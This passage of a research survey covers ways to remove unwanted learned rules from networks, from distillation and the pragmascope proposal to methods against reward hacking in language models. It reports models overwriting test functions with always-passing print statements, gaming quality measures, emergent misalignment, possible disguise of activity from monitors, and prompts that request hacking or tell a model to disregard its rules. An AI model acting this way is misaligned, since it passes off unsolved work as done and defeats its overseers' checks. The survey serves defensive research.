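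Resetting only the last layers also leaves intact any rule stored in earlier layers. The channels that tracked cheese in the other maze-solving agent were about halfway through the network. A full reset would erase them along with the network's world model. That is practical for a small agent with a full replay buffer, but a large language model would have to repeat most of its training.

### Training a fresh network on the old one's outputs

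Distillation trains a new network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of an existing one, the teacher. The student can start from random weights without relearning everything from raw data. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) investigated whether the student also acquires abilities that the teacher has but no longer shows.

Researchers trained a language model with 100 million parameters on English and Korean, and a second model of the same design on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only one until their outputs were almost identical on both languages. The bilingual model now behaved as if it had lost its Korean. But when the researchers trained both models on Korean text, the bilingual model relearned the language much faster than the English-only model learned it, so their weights still differed in a way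 their outputs had not shown. A third model, which started from random weights and imitated the same English-only model, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model did. The researchers found the same pattern with arithmetic, where the unwanted ability was multiplication and division.

In practice nobody has a perfect teacher, so Lee and colleagues also suppressed the unwanted ability with standard methods and distilled the result. The students again relearned the ability much more slowly than models that had only been suppressed. How well this worked depended on the teacher. In the arithmetic task, the best suppression method left 80% accuracy on addition and subtraction and 1.3% on the unwanted problems. A weaker method left 62% and 6.8%, and its student was less resistant to relearning.

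A complete restart is expensive, so they also tried a partial one. They damaged the suppressed model's weights θ by mixing in random noise N,

θ_damaged = (1 − α)θ + αβN

and then trained the damaged model to imitate the undamaged one. The fraction α sets how much of the old network to discard, and β sets the size of the noise. With α = 0 nothing changes, and with α = β = 1 the student starts from random weights. More damage made the removal more robust but took more computation to repair. At its strongest setting, the method matched a model retrained from scratch on filtered data for 60–80% of the computation.

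These experiments removed abilities but did not test preferences or heuristics, and their logic only partly carries over. A student copies whatever the teacher does on the inputs used for distillation. If the maze agent's leftover preference for red affects its moves in those mazes, the student will learn that preference too. If the mazes contain only black crosses, the preference will rarely affect the agent's moves and may not be passed on. The student could still learn to value either black or crosses, because those mazes don't distinguish between them.

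Distillation can preserve more of the model's competence than a reset, because the teacher supplies the right outputs and no replay buffer is needed. But it also preserves more of the model's faults. A reset agent learns again from rewards, so it can discard a bad rule that the old agent followed openly, provided that following the rule lowers its reward. A distilled student would copy the rule. Engineers would first have to suppress the rule in the teacher, by retraining on B or in some other way, and then distill to remove what the suppression had only hidden.

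### From mazes to large models

The maze experiment tests only half of Ruthenis's proposal, showing that preferences learned for A can outlast training on B. It gives little evidence about whether new rules attach cleanly to a concept the agent already has, because the agents started with random weights. An agent trained only on red crosses had never seen a ring and had no reason to represent one before rings became its goal. A pretrained language model knows about a great many things before anyone gives it a reward. That might make the right concept easier to reward, or it might give the model more ways to earn the reward for the wrong reason.

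Developers usually train large models on several objectives in sequence, starting with text prediction, then imitation of good answers, then rewards. *Value Drifts* (2025) tracked the values that Llama-3 and Qwen-3 models expressed during the later stages. Imitation generally established those values, and later training on people's preferences between answers rarely changed them. This resembles the persistence in the mazes. But models trained on the same preference data with different algorithms expressed different values, so the order of the objectives is only part of the explanation. The study also measured only the values that models express, and later training can hide a behaviour without removing it.

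The effect could be weaker in larger networks. A commenter on Turner's proposal argued that each update changes a very large network only slightly, so what it learns early should have less influence on what it learns later. The commenter also noted that developers usually train larger networks on more data, which might cancel this out. Brown and Young's agents were all small, so their results can't show whether the effect weakens with size.

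A more direct test would start with a pretrained model that recognises both the old goal and the new one. Researchers could train it on A, then retrain some copies on B alone and others on B with the old goal present but unrewarded. If the old preference survived only in the copies retrained on B alone, changing the objective would be a workable way to remove known rules. It would still leave the rules that serve both objectives, and those worry Ruthenis most.

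## Penalising heuristics throughout training

Changing a model's objective comes too late to stop heuristics from forming, and rules that serve both objectives can survive the change. In the same 2022 essay, Ruthenis suggests the more radical plan of penalising heuristics from the start of training, so that few exist when general-purpose search appears. This requires a tool that can distinguish heuristics from parts of the world model, and nobody has built one. OpenAI researchers have trained small networks under a simpler constraint, a limit on the number of connections, but one still learned a shallow rule.

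### The proposal

The pragmascope is a tool proposed by John Wentworth that would list the natural abstractions in a training dataset. A natural abstraction is roughly a concept, such as temperature, that many different learners would arrive at because of how the world is structured.

Engineers would first train a model to predict the data, with a harsh penalty on every circuit that matches nothing on the list. Ruthenis gives no formula, but training might minimise

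L = L_prediction + λ Σ size(c)

where the sum covers the circuits c that match no listed abstraction and λ is large. In a bird classifier, circuits that represent water or birds would cost nothing, while a circuit that turned water into the answer "waterbird" would be expensive. The penalty should keep purging such rules and leave only the world model. Training would continue until the model could represent general-purpose search, which it would learn from modelling the people in its data.

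Engineers would then reward the model for carrying out instructions in ordinary language. They would loosen the first penalty, presumably because the model now needs some machinery for acting that no list of abstractions would contain. They would also add a general penalty on complexity, to stop the model from building a separate and possibly faulty procedure for interpreting instructions when it could reuse its model of people. Errors in its model of people would also cause errors in prediction, so training would tend to correct them. The finished system would work out what a person meant, including unstated limits, such as that someone who asks for a lot of strawberries doesn't want people killed to get them. It would then plan how to achieve what the person meant.

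Such a model would be slow because it would have to work out its rules afresh each time. A chess program with stored rules might choose a move at once, while one that searches three moves deep, with 30 options at each step, must consider 27,000 sequences. Some researchers favour penalising slow computation as a defence against deception, but Ruthenis rejects this because it would encourage the fast built-in rules that the plan tries to prevent. A stored rule can outlast the goal it was learned for, unlike a rule worked out for the current task and goal. Keeping the model slow might be difficult, since any time limit during instruction training would again reward stored rules.

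### Natural abstractions

The natural abstraction hypothesis has two main parts, according to the LessWrong reference page *Natural Abstraction*. The first is that the information about a system that matters far away from it is much simpler than the system itself. The second is that many kinds of mind will learn to use roughly the same summaries. *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025), a progress report by Wentworth and David Lorell, illustrates this with a gas in a box. Every collision between molecules amplifies uncertainty about their motion. Soon the only useful information left, for a human or a superintelligent observer, is the gas's energy, its volume and the number of molecules.

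Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, make part of this precise. A latent is a variable Λ that a learner uses to explain its observations. For two observations X₁ and X₂, it is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

- **Mediation:** P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ). Once you know Λ, neither observation tells you anything more about the other.
- **Redundancy:** H(Λ | X₁) ≤ ε and H(Λ | X₂) ≤ ε, where H measures the remaining uncertainty and ε is small. Either observation is nearly enough to determine Λ by itself.

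Temperature meets both conditions for two well-separated parts of a gas at equilibrium. The bias of a die meets the first, since the rolls are independent once you know the bias, but a short run of rolls doesn't reveal its exact value.

Suppose two learners, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂, and each uses a latent that satisfies mediation. Wentworth and Lorell proved that Alice can guarantee that Bob's latent determines hers, whichever one he uses, only if hers is natural. Bob could use X₁ or X₂ itself as his latent, so Alice's must be recoverable from each alone. Conversely, a latent that is recoverable from each alone contains only information that X₁ and X₂ share, and any latent that satisfies mediation must contain that information. The result still holds approximately if the conditions hold only approximately.

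This would give the pragmascope a criterion for what counts as a concept that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. But some sets of observations have no natural latent, and the theorem assumes that the learners already make the same predictions and divide the world into observations in the same way. It doesn't show that gradient descent will find natural latents. According to *The Plan − 2025 Update*, the theory describes what information has to pass between parts of a system but covers much less about how to represent it, and how networks encode the structure of their environment is "wide open". The penalty depends on this missing part, because applying it requires determining whether a given circuit matches a given abstraction.

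Evidence from trained networks supports only a weak form of the hypothesis. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) found that much of the reported similarity between networks' overall representations is an artefact of their width and depth. After correction for this, the representations still matched in which inputs are close neighbours. Two networks might both represent a robin as closer to a sparrow than to a lorry without having the same set of concepts.

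*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found that they converge mainly in the layers that process the input, while their reasoning differs. A tool might therefore find shared concepts for objects and words more easily than the shared concepts for planning that the proposal also needs. Some of the resemblance between models comes from their architecture, since untrained models were more alike than trained ones (0.864 against 0.612 on a similarity measure with a maximum of 1).

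Concepts that matter to people may be even harder to identify with the pragmascope. A commenter on *The Plan − 2025 Update* argued that "love" and "humour" may be natural only for minds built like ours. If the pragmascope's list omitted them, the penalty would remove concepts the model needs to understand what people mean.

### What the penalty would catch

Even a working pragmascope might not list the right things. In the chess book where a red arrow marks every best move, the link between arrow and move is a real regularity in the data, so there is no obvious reason why a tool for finding regularities would omit it. Ruthenis describes the world model as the statistical correlations across the training data, which would include the arrow rule. The penalty might therefore remove rules about what to do but keep many spurious cues, unless the data also included positions where the arrow was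 wrong.

The penalty could also delete circuits that the model needs. In language models that do arithmetic, some important neurons respond to results in a particular range, such as 150 to 180. Such a range is unlikely to appear on any list of natural abstractions, so a model trained under the penalty would have to find another method or do arithmetic badly. In BERT, the better rule for comparing sentences came to depend on simple word-matching components that formed first, so removing those components early might have prevented the better rule from forming.

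Another commenter on *The Plan − 2025 Update* estimated, without a rigorous derivation, how much this could slow learning. If a solution has 1,000 parts that are useless until all are in place, a method that makes small local changes needs a number of steps that grows like e^(1000c), where c depends on the update rule. If the model can learn the solution in useful pieces of at most 50 parts, the number grows like e^(50c). If the penalty deletes rough intermediate circuits, the model has to learn larger pieces at once, and some abilities could become practically impossible to learn.

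*Research Agenda*, an essay Ruthenis published in September 2025, supports this concern. It accepts that the efficient way to find a clean structure may pass through structures that are not clean, whereas the 2022 penalty would require clean structure throughout training. Applying the penalty only at the end would avoid this problem but would give the heuristics time to form.

### Choosing the goal

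Erik Jenner, replying to Ruthenis, argued that even if the first stage produces a clean world model, instruction training could give it the wrong goal. A model that understands people can work out both what an instruction literally means and what the speaker wants. If asked to clear someone's calendar for Friday, it could delete the appointments or contact everyone to rearrange them. Which it learns to do depends on the reward, so designers would still need one that reliably reflects what people mean.

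Even a correct reward might not be enough because, as Jenner points out, a rich world model makes many high-reward goals accessible. If a world model contained 10,000 equally accessible concepts, specifying any one of them would take about 13 bits (log₂ 10,000), so a complexity penalty would not favour "what the speaker wants" over "the number in my reward register". The two goals earn the same reward when the reward is correct, and the register goal earns more when the reward is wrong.

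This is a strong objection to the claim that the penalties would select the intended goal. The register example applies only if the model already represents its own training, and designers could try to keep information about that out of the data. They can't keep out literal meanings, which any good model of language includes, so they would need training episodes in which the literal and intended readings lead to different rewards. The first penalty could make those episodes more effective, since no older rule would already be earning the reward and weakening the signal, but the episodes would still be what selects the goal.

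Charlie Steiner objected that removing heuristics may make a model better at learning the wrong thing, namely to satisfy the people who judge its obedience. Steiner pointed out that many alignment plans avoid this by using limited reward data and relying on the learner's tendency to prefer a sensible interpretation. Those plans would be less safe with a better optimiser that lacked this tendency.

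The argument requires judges who make predictable mistakes and a model that can predict them. The pragmascope plan would supply such a model, since its first stage aims to model people as accurately as possible. Judges would make fewer exploitable mistakes on tasks where instruments can check the result, such as whether a bridge holds a given load. The argument is also weaker as a case for leaving heuristics alone. The *CoinRun* agent and the bird classifiers got stuck on accidental patterns in their training data, and those experiments didn't show how to make a model settle on a sensible rule instead.

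Steiner suggested arranging the data to favour such rules, but also suggested that designers could have the AI judge what is good using a model of people that they endorse for reasons beyond its accuracy, or penalise abstractions based on people's judgements about which ones are human. The last idea is close to the pragmascope, but it would give up on an objective list of abstractions to get one more likely to include love and humour.

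Another reader, Jobst Heitzig, proposed changing the update rule. Each step would follow the direction d with the smallest value of d · (x − x₀) among those within an angle α of the steepest improvement, where x is the current weights and x₀ the starting weights. This should lead to a solution near the starting point. Ruthenis doubted that it would change much, which seems right, because each step would still have to improve the score immediately. Ruthenis had come to think that the only way to avoid greedy training was for people to design the system themselves.

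### A world model without an agent

*Research Agenda* drops the instruction-following stage. It aims for a world model that people can read, with no agent attached. People would use the model to find knowledge that could reduce the danger from advanced AI, such as reliable ways to interpret or align other systems. Because there is no reward, Jenner's question about which goal the reward selects doesn't arise. The system would also have no rules for acting that a planner could inherit.

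The method is to compress a large and varied dataset into the shortest possible description in a language people can read, such as Python. A program of 2,000 characters takes about 16,000 bits, while a network with a million 16-bit weights takes 16 million, so the compressor would use an unreadable network only where it couldn't find a much shorter program. Ruthenis expects short descriptions to exist because people understand complicated things by breaking them into simple parts, as biologists do when they explain a body in terms of organs, tissues and cells. This again relies on the natural abstraction hypothesis.

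The plan also requires a way to recognise the same abstraction in changing data. The front page of a news site describes different events each day, so no fixed rule can connect its words to things in the world. Learning an abstraction requires grouping many examples of it together, but grouping them requires already knowing the abstraction. In 2025 Ruthenis had only preliminary ideas for solving this problem, but thought the whole project might take three to five years.

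Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, objected that a good world model needs an agent to build it. One could study the wrinkles in shirts forever, and only something that cares about particular outcomes has a reason to study one thing over another. Ruthenis replied that people could choose the data, and that a world model needn't store every possible concept. People can put together the idea of a triangular lightbulb when asked, without having stored it beforehand. This reply answers the objection for subjects where people know what data to collect. It is less convincing for inventions, where much of the difficulty is choosing which of countless combinations to try. People would have to make those choices for the system, which could make it much less powerful.

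A commenter who works on program induction, the automatic discovery of programs that explain data, thought the plan would need a revolution in the field, or even a complete solution to its central problem. Ruthenis answered that new approaches can make old problems easier, much as cars removed the need to breed faster horses. The analogy shows only that such a breakthrough is possible. The commenter then asked what was new about this approach, and whether research on natural abstractions had produced any practical algorithm. Ruthenis offered to answer in private, so readers can't assess the reply.

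Other commenters worried about safety. One warned that someone could attach a powerful world model to a reinforcement learning system and turn it into an agent. Ruthenis agreed that researchers should not publish the most powerful compression methods openly. Another argued that a model of a world with people in it has to model agents, some of which might try to influence whoever is running the model. Ruthenis suggested using only data about physics or biology where possible. That would reduce the risk, but it would rule out the 2022 plan, in which the model learns general-purpose search from people.

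### Weight-sparse transformers

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI came closest to building something like the first stage. They trained small language models on Python code, keeping only the largest weights in each matrix after each update and setting the rest to zero. They started with dense networks and gradually kept fewer weights, until only about 1 in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models. They also limited activations, so that only about a quarter of the values at each point could be nonzero.

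To see whether this made the networks easier to understand, they wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string, and trained pruning masks to find the smallest circuit that could do each one. The circuits in sparse models had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in dense models with similar prediction loss. Removing a circuit from the full sparse model badly damaged performance on that circuit's task, so the model did depend on the circuit. The circuit for closing strings used just nine connections. It detected the opening quotation mark, recorded whether it was single or double, and copied that information to the end of the string.

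Sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same ability, both to train and to run. When the total number of weights stayed the same, making a model sparser made its circuits simpler but its predictions worse. Larger models improved this tradeoff, but Gao and colleagues could not keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They think models trained this way are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones.

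One of the circuits was a shallow heuristic. The model had to close a list with one bracket or two, depending on whether the list was inside another. It averaged an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text and used two if the average was high enough. Suppose the threshold is 0.15. A simple list with one open bracket in 10 words and symbols gives 0.1, and a nested list with two gives 0.2, so the model closes both correctly. But a nested list with two open brackets in 40 words and symbols gives 0.05, so the model closes it with only one bracket.

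Gao and colleagues predicted this failure from the circuit and confirmed it in the full model. They also made the model close too many brackets by putting unmatched ones in a comment before the list. Long lists caused dense models of similar ability to fail too, so sparsity did not create the heuristic, though it made it easy to find. The sparsity limit put no pressure on the model to remove the heuristic, because it restricts how many connections a model has, not what they compute. The bracket rule needs only four connections, so a strict limit might even favour such rules over more reliable ones that need more.

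To try to study an existing dense model, they also trained a sparse model together with "bridges" that translate activity between the two models in both directions. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change, the dense model became much more likely to write the other type. This could help researchers find heuristics in models that are too expensive to retrain, but the results are preliminary and cover only two simple tasks.

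A penalty on heuristics would have to depend on what each circuit computes. *Selective regularization for alignment-focused representation engineering* describes a small step in that direction, using a network that represents colours. A training penalty fixed the position of red in the network's internal activity, and related colours gathered nearby. This gives one named concept a known location but doesn't restrict what else the network learns. For a narrow subject such as Python syntax, engineers could write a list of permitted concepts by hand and penalise circuits that match none of them. The list would surely include nesting depth, and the bracket circuit might pass as a match, because in short lists its average rises with the true depth. The engineers would have to include long lists or stray brackets in the data to distinguish the average from the true depth.

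## Applying removal to language models that exploit their reward

Reward hacking is getting a high reward in a way that the designers did not intend. A language model trained to write code that passes tests might rewrite the tests, or write a program that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected answers. It has then learned to pass the tests instead of solving the problem, much as an image classifier might learn to detect a watery background instead of a waterbird. But with reward hacking the training objective itself may be at fault, and removing a rule from the model achieves little if training continues to reward it.

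### A learned rule or a faulty reward

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (Meek, Cox and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes reward hacking from goal misgeneralisation by when the failure becomes visible. The CoinRun agent had a correct reward, and its unintended goal showed only after the coin was moved. A model that rewrites its tests misbehaves during training, so a developer who reads the transcripts could notice.

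Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, used a faulty reward to train two small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, on LeetCode programming problems. A solution earned 0.5 points if it compiled and 3 more if it passed every test. The models could also overwrite the function that ran the tests, although no prompt suggested it. Both tried this from the start but failed, because their replacement tests included checks that their own solutions couldn't pass. After about 10 training steps, they switched to honest attempts. After about 25, they went back to overwriting the function, but now replaced the checks with print statements that always succeed.

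The models returned to hacking because they rarely got reward for solving problems honestly. When the problems were easier, Phi-4-mini kept solving them honestly, but Llama, which solved fewer, still returned to hacking. When the researchers limited how many correct solutions could count in each update, hacking returned sooner when the limit was lower.

Something like gradient starvation then keeps the hack in place. The training method, GRPO, has the model attempt each problem several times and gives each attempt an advantage:

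A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

Here r is the attempt's reward. Updates make attempts with a positive advantage more likely. Once every attempt earns the full 3.5 points by rewriting the tests, every reward equals the mean, so there is no signal left for learning honest programming.

A faulty reward can therefore produce a learned heuristic. To tell which of the two is causing a model to hack, developers can close the loophole in training and check whether the model still looks for others. They can also forbid hacking, but this test is less decisive. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026), reinforcement learning on exploitable coding tasks led all four models to hack, and prohibitions in the prompt only delayed and reduced the hacking while the reward was still reinforcing it. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested models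 that had finished training on puzzles such as Wordle and found some hacking even under an explicit ban. Those models had either learned the habit in earlier training or worked out the hack from the instruction to win.

### Correcting the judge

When no test can check an answer, developers often use a reward model, a network trained on human preferences to score answers. Reward models tend to favour headings, bullet points and bold text, even when the content is wrong. This shallow heuristic in the reward model becomes a faulty reward for any model trained on its scores.

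Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SteerRM*, suppressed this preference without retraining the judge, in three steps.

1. A language model wrote 500 answers with Markdown formatting, then a plain version of each with the same words.
2. The researchers ran both versions through the judge and used an existing sparse autoencoder to find features that responded to the formatting. They ranked each feature by μ/(σ + ε), where μ is its average increase on the formatted version, σ measures how much the increase varies between pairs, and ε is a small constant. They kept the top ten.
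3. Whenever the judge scores an answer, SteerRM sets those ten features to zero and rebuilds the activity from the rest.

Most of the highest-ranked candidates were in layers 1 to 3, and some did little more than detect a pair of asterisks. Unlike SHIFT, the method discards the autoencoder's error term, so the researchers used only the first ten layers, where the autoencoder reproduced the judge's activity well.

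Six judges built on Llama 3.1 8B had to choose between a right and a wrong answer. The right answer had better formatting than the wrong one in the easy set, the same formatting in the normal set, and worse formatting in the hard set. The table shows average accuracy (%).

| | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original judges | 88.1 | 74.2 | 46.2 |
| With SteerRM | 83.0 | 73.1 | 53.5 |

Accuracy rose by 7.3 points on the hard set and fell by 5.1 on the easy one, where formatting had been helping. A judge that ignored formatting should do about equally well on all three sets. The accuracy gap between the easy and hard sets shrank from 42 points to about 30, so by this measure about 70% of the bias remained.

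The researchers also tried a cruder edit, subtracting the average difference in activity between formatted and plain answers, which did far more damage. One judge, Skywork, then scored 20.8% on the easy set and 81.5% on the hard one, which means it had started to prefer plain text. On the normal set it scored 54%, barely above guessing. Features chosen on one judge also transferred imperfectly to others. The features chosen on Skywork raised the Tulu judge's hard-set accuracy from 33.9% to 62.3% but lowered its average over the three sets from 66.5% to 60.0%.

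Stripping the markup would be simpler, as would deleting the gendered words in SHIFT's benchmark, but Sun and colleagues left it out of their main comparison. They also tested politeness, which is harder to delete. Adding phrases like "glad to help" to wrong answers lowered Skywork's accuracy from 65.5% to 61.0%, and suppressing politeness features raised it to 66.0%. That test had only 200 items, so the recovery was ten answers.

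The edit changed how the judge scores answers. The researchers didn't train a language model on the corrected scores, so it is unknown whether the edit would change what a model learns to pursue.

### Recovering a reward from behaviour

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, worked from the other end and tried to reconstruct the reward that a trained model appears to follow. They compared the model's answers before and after training on a reward model's scores. Under the usual assumptions, the reward for answer y to prompt x is

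R(x, y) = β log[P_after(y | x) / P_before(y | x)] + c(x)

where β is a constant and c(x) is the same for every answer to that prompt. With β = 1, an answer that training made three times as likely gets about 1.1 more (log 3) than one whose probability didn't change. A separate network learns to estimate R, and a sparse autoencoder splits the estimate into features. The researchers then looked for features that contributed unusually much to the reward on known hacks, and retrained the model with a penalty on them.

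In a synthetic test, the method cut the gap between the proxy reward and the true reward from 1.86 to 0.41 and raised the true reward from 3.52 to 4.38. In a test of excessive caution, it reduced refusals of harmless requests from 23.4% to 8.2%. The method needs perhaps 100 to 500 labelled examples of reward hacking, so someone must already know what the hacking looks like.

The formula gives a reward for any model whose behaviour has changed, including one that acts on reflexes, so a reconstructed reward doesn't by itself show that the model has a goal. Beigi and colleagues also acknowledge that many different rewards can explain the same behaviour. Their results show that the reconstruction is useful for changing what the model does, but not that the model represents the reward or plans to increase it.

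### Penalising a shortcut direction during training

Wu and Tang looked for signs of hacking in the model's activations. They wrote 80 pairs of sentences on subjects other than programming. In one pair, a worker is judged by how many support tickets they close. One sentence describes the worker closing tickets without fixing anything, and the other describes the worker fixing the underlying problem. Wu and Tang averaged the difference in activations between the two kinds of sentence over 60 of the pairs to get a "shortcut" direction.

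Attempts that rewrote the tests scored higher along this direction. A randomly chosen hacking attempt scored above a randomly chosen honest one 97% of the time, compared with 51% to 57% for directions that represented verbosity, formality or code style.

The researchers used the score to change the reward. Let z be the number of standard deviations by which an attempt's shortcut score exceeds the average for its group. When z is positive, the reward r becomes

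r′ = r[1 − α/(1 + e^(−z))]

Suppose a successful hack earns 3.5 points and has z = 1. With α = 1, it still earns 0.94, more than the 0.5 for honest code that compiles but fails the tests. With α = 2, it earns −1.62. This probably explains why Phi-4-mini hacked 84.0% of the time with α = 1 but only 24.9% with α = 2.

The table shows percentages on LeetCode test problems, with α = 2. The researchers measured hacking with the loophole open and problem-solving with it closed.

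| Model | Hacking, no penalty | Hacking, penalty | Solved, no penalty | Solved, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 99.9 | 24.9 | 1.2 | 12.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 78.9 | 15.1 | 1.9 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 79.0 | 18.1 | 11.5 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.2 | 16.0 | 14.0 | 24.5 |

Phi-4-mini and Llama recovered most of the ability they would have gained from honest training, since versions that never had access to the tests solved 15.2% and 6.8%. With α = 2, the formula also gives a negative reward to any correct solution whose shortcut score is slightly above average. Even so, the penalty did almost no harm to models that couldn't edit the tests.

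A language model that read each attempt and penalised apparent hacking did nearly as well, with hack rates of 31.6% for Phi-4-mini and 23.6% for Llama. Wu and Tang acknowledge that removing write access would be simpler still. The internal signal would be most useful for loopholes that developers haven't noticed, but the experiment contained only one loophole. The direction carried over from everyday sentences to code, but Wu and Tang didn't test whether the penalised models would hack less in other domains. The two additional benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP, also consist of programming problems and measured only ability.

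Because the penalty changed the models' weights, it comes closer to changing a goal than editing the judge does. But all four models still rewrote tests on 15% to 25% of problems when they could. They may have learned to aim for working code, or merely to avoid whatever produces a high shortcut score. Meek and colleagues warn against training on such signals because capable models can learn to disguise their activity. Actual test-rewriting also fell, so disguise alone can't explain the result, but disguise could become a problem in stronger models.

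### Steering a model while it works

Meek and colleagues intervened only while the model was working and did not change its weights. They gave Qwen3.5-27B long programming tasks in which it edits files and runs commands for up to 120 turns. The tasks come from ImpossibleBench, which corrupts the tests so that only a hack can pass them. The researchers measured the model's ability on the same tasks with correct tests.

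From 24 transcripts that ended in a hack, the researchers compared sentences in which the model was hacking with sentences in which it declined to. The difference gave a direction v in the activity h at layer 35. They then capped the activity along v:

h ← h − max(0, v · h − τ)v

A cap τ of −8 lowers a token's value along v from −3 to −8 but leaves a value of −10 unchanged. They also tried adding a fixed amount of a second direction at every token. They used gradient descent to find this direction, optimizing it to make sentences such as "I should not cheat here" more likely and the recorded hacking sentences less likely.

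| Intervention | Hacked (%) | Submitted honestly (%) | Solved the original tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27 | 60 | 75 |
| Cap at −8 | 3 | 72 | 77 |
| Cap at −12 | 0 | 75 | 72 |
| Adding the optimised direction (strength 16) | 0 | 92 | 82 |
| Capping the optimised direction at −8 | 2 | 75 | 63 |
| Written rules against hacking | 2 | 78 | 77 |

Each figure comes from 60 runs, two on each of 30 tasks. The fall in hacking is too large to be chance, but the 90% interval for the original solve rate is 65% to 83%, so most of the differences in ability could be noise.

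Written rules in the prompt worked about as well as steering, but they were easy to defeat. Most of the benefit disappeared when the researchers added a sentence telling the model that its only goal was to pass the tests and that it should disregard rules to the contrary. They didn't give the steered models the same sentence, so the comparison doesn't establish that steering is more robust.

The coding directions also had some effect on ordinary written requests that invite the model to game a stated measure of quality. The model originally gamed the measure in 42% of its answers. After the researchers adjusted the strength on a separate set of examples, the first direction reduced gaming to 28% and degenerate answers from 4% to 1%. The optimised direction reduced gaming to 23% but raised degenerate answers to 11%. A new version, trained towards refusals that didn't mention submitting code,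 reduced gaming to 6%, also with 11% degenerate answers. In short stories, steering towards hacking made characters lie more often, and steering away from it made them somewhat more honest.

So the first direction represents something broader than a trick for passing tests, but it doesn't cleanly represent a goal. Sentences in which the model declined a hack often came just before it submitted its work. Steering away from hacking therefore also pushes the model towards finishing, and some of the improvement may come from the model giving up sooner on an impossible task. Steering leaves the weights unchanged, so switching it off restores the original model.

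### Asking for the bad behaviour in training

Inoculation prompting is meant to prevent a bad behaviour from becoming the model's default. Developers train the model with a prompt that requests the behaviour, then deploy it without that prompt. One prompt in *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) includes the request "Please reward hack whenever you get the opportunity" and the explanation that this will help the developers understand their training environments.

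The method can be thought of as deliberate gradient starvation. If the prompt raises the probability of a reckless answer from 0.05 to 0.90, the signal for learning that answer falls by roughly nine-tenths, so training does much less to make recklessness the model's default.

*Countdown-Code* (2026) tested this with number puzzles in which the model could edit the file that checked its answers. Two Qwen models exploited the loophole almost 100% of the time with the training prompt and almost never without it. Models that learn to hack can also start to misbehave in unrelated ways, which researchers call emergent misalignment. *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger test by MacDiarmid and colleagues in production training, where inoculation prompting reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90%, even when the models still learned to hack. *Neologism Inoculation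 Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) reports that Anthropic has used the method in training Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview.

Africa and Holmes also trained three models of 27 to 32 billion parameters on examples of gaming a measure of quality. They tested a version of inoculation prompting that mixes in clean examples. On a scale from 0 to 100, it reduced gaming on new requests from 78 to 17 in Qwen and from 81 to 18 in Gemma, but only from 44 to 31 in OLMo.

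However, inoculation changed when the models behaved badly without erasing their disposition to do so. In another version, Africa and Holmes replaced the English prompt with an artificial word that they removed before deployment. When they restored the word in a model trained on reckless advice, the recklessness returned. Other triggers may also bring such behaviour back.

The method also works poorly when no prompt can produce the behaviour before training. In reinforcement learning, a prompt that asks for hacks can lead the model to try more of them. If a prompt appears throughout training, both good and bad behaviour can come to depend on it and weaken when it is removed.

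### Putting the behaviour in removable weights

Inoculation adapters replace the prompt with a LoRA, a small trainable addition to the model's weights. Riché and colleagues first trained an adapter, D_bad, on examples that showed only the unwanted trait. They then froze D_bad, attached it to the model, and trained a second adapter, D_task, on the real task data, which showed both the wanted and the unwanted traits. Finally, they discarded D_bad. If W is the original weights, the model trains as W + D_bad + D_task but runs as W + D_task. Because D_bad already produces the unwanted trait, training puts less pressure on D_task to learn it.

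They tested the idea in nine setups.

| Model | Wanted trait | Unwanted trait |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Stating how confident it is | Poetic style |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Citing academic sources | Emergent misalignment from medical advice |
| OLMo 2 32B | Technical vocabulary | Emergent misalignment from financial advice |
| Qwen2.5 7B | French | Writing in capitals |
| Qwen2.5 7B | French | Emergent misalignment from sports advice |
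| Qwen3 32B | Promoting products | Emergent misalignment from sports advice |
| Llama 3.1 70B | French | Writing in a cipher |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Writing in capitals | Hate speech |
| Gemma 2 27B | Writing in capitals | Sycophancy (agreeing with the user's mistakes) |

The last three experiments test traits that a prompt can't reliably produce. The cipher, for example, shifts the first letter of each word by seven places, the second by eight and so on, which turns "oui" into "vcr". The task data contained only French in this cipher. Models trained with an inoculation adapter learned to write ordinary French, which was not in those data, and did not reliably learn the cipher. Inoculation prompting failed to stop the model from learning the cipher, because the original model couldn't write it on request.

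Across the nine setups, methods that suppressed the unwanted trait more strongly generally kept less of the wanted one. The basic adapter suppressed the unwanted trait strongly but kept less of the wanted trait than inoculation prompting did. Riché and colleagues therefore added gates, which are trainable controls that reduce the frozen adapter's effect on some inputs. With gates, the adapter kept more of the wanted trait but suppressed the unwanted one somewhat less. A version that also gated the task adapter kept about as much of the wanted trait as ordinary training did, but suppressed the unwanted trait less.

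On average, these three versions offered better trade-offs than the four alternatives in the study, but the confidence intervals are too wide to tell how much better. The true uncertainty may be larger, because the intervals in the four setups on emergent misalignment were calculated as if all 480 answers were independent, although they are ten answers to each of 48 questions. These intervals also reflect variation between answers, not between repeated training runs.

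Control adapters suggest that what the first adapter learned matters. A random adapter of the same size made almost no difference. An adapter trained on an unrelated trait somewhat weakened both the wanted and the unwanted trait, so part of the effect may come from training with any learned adapter and then removing it.

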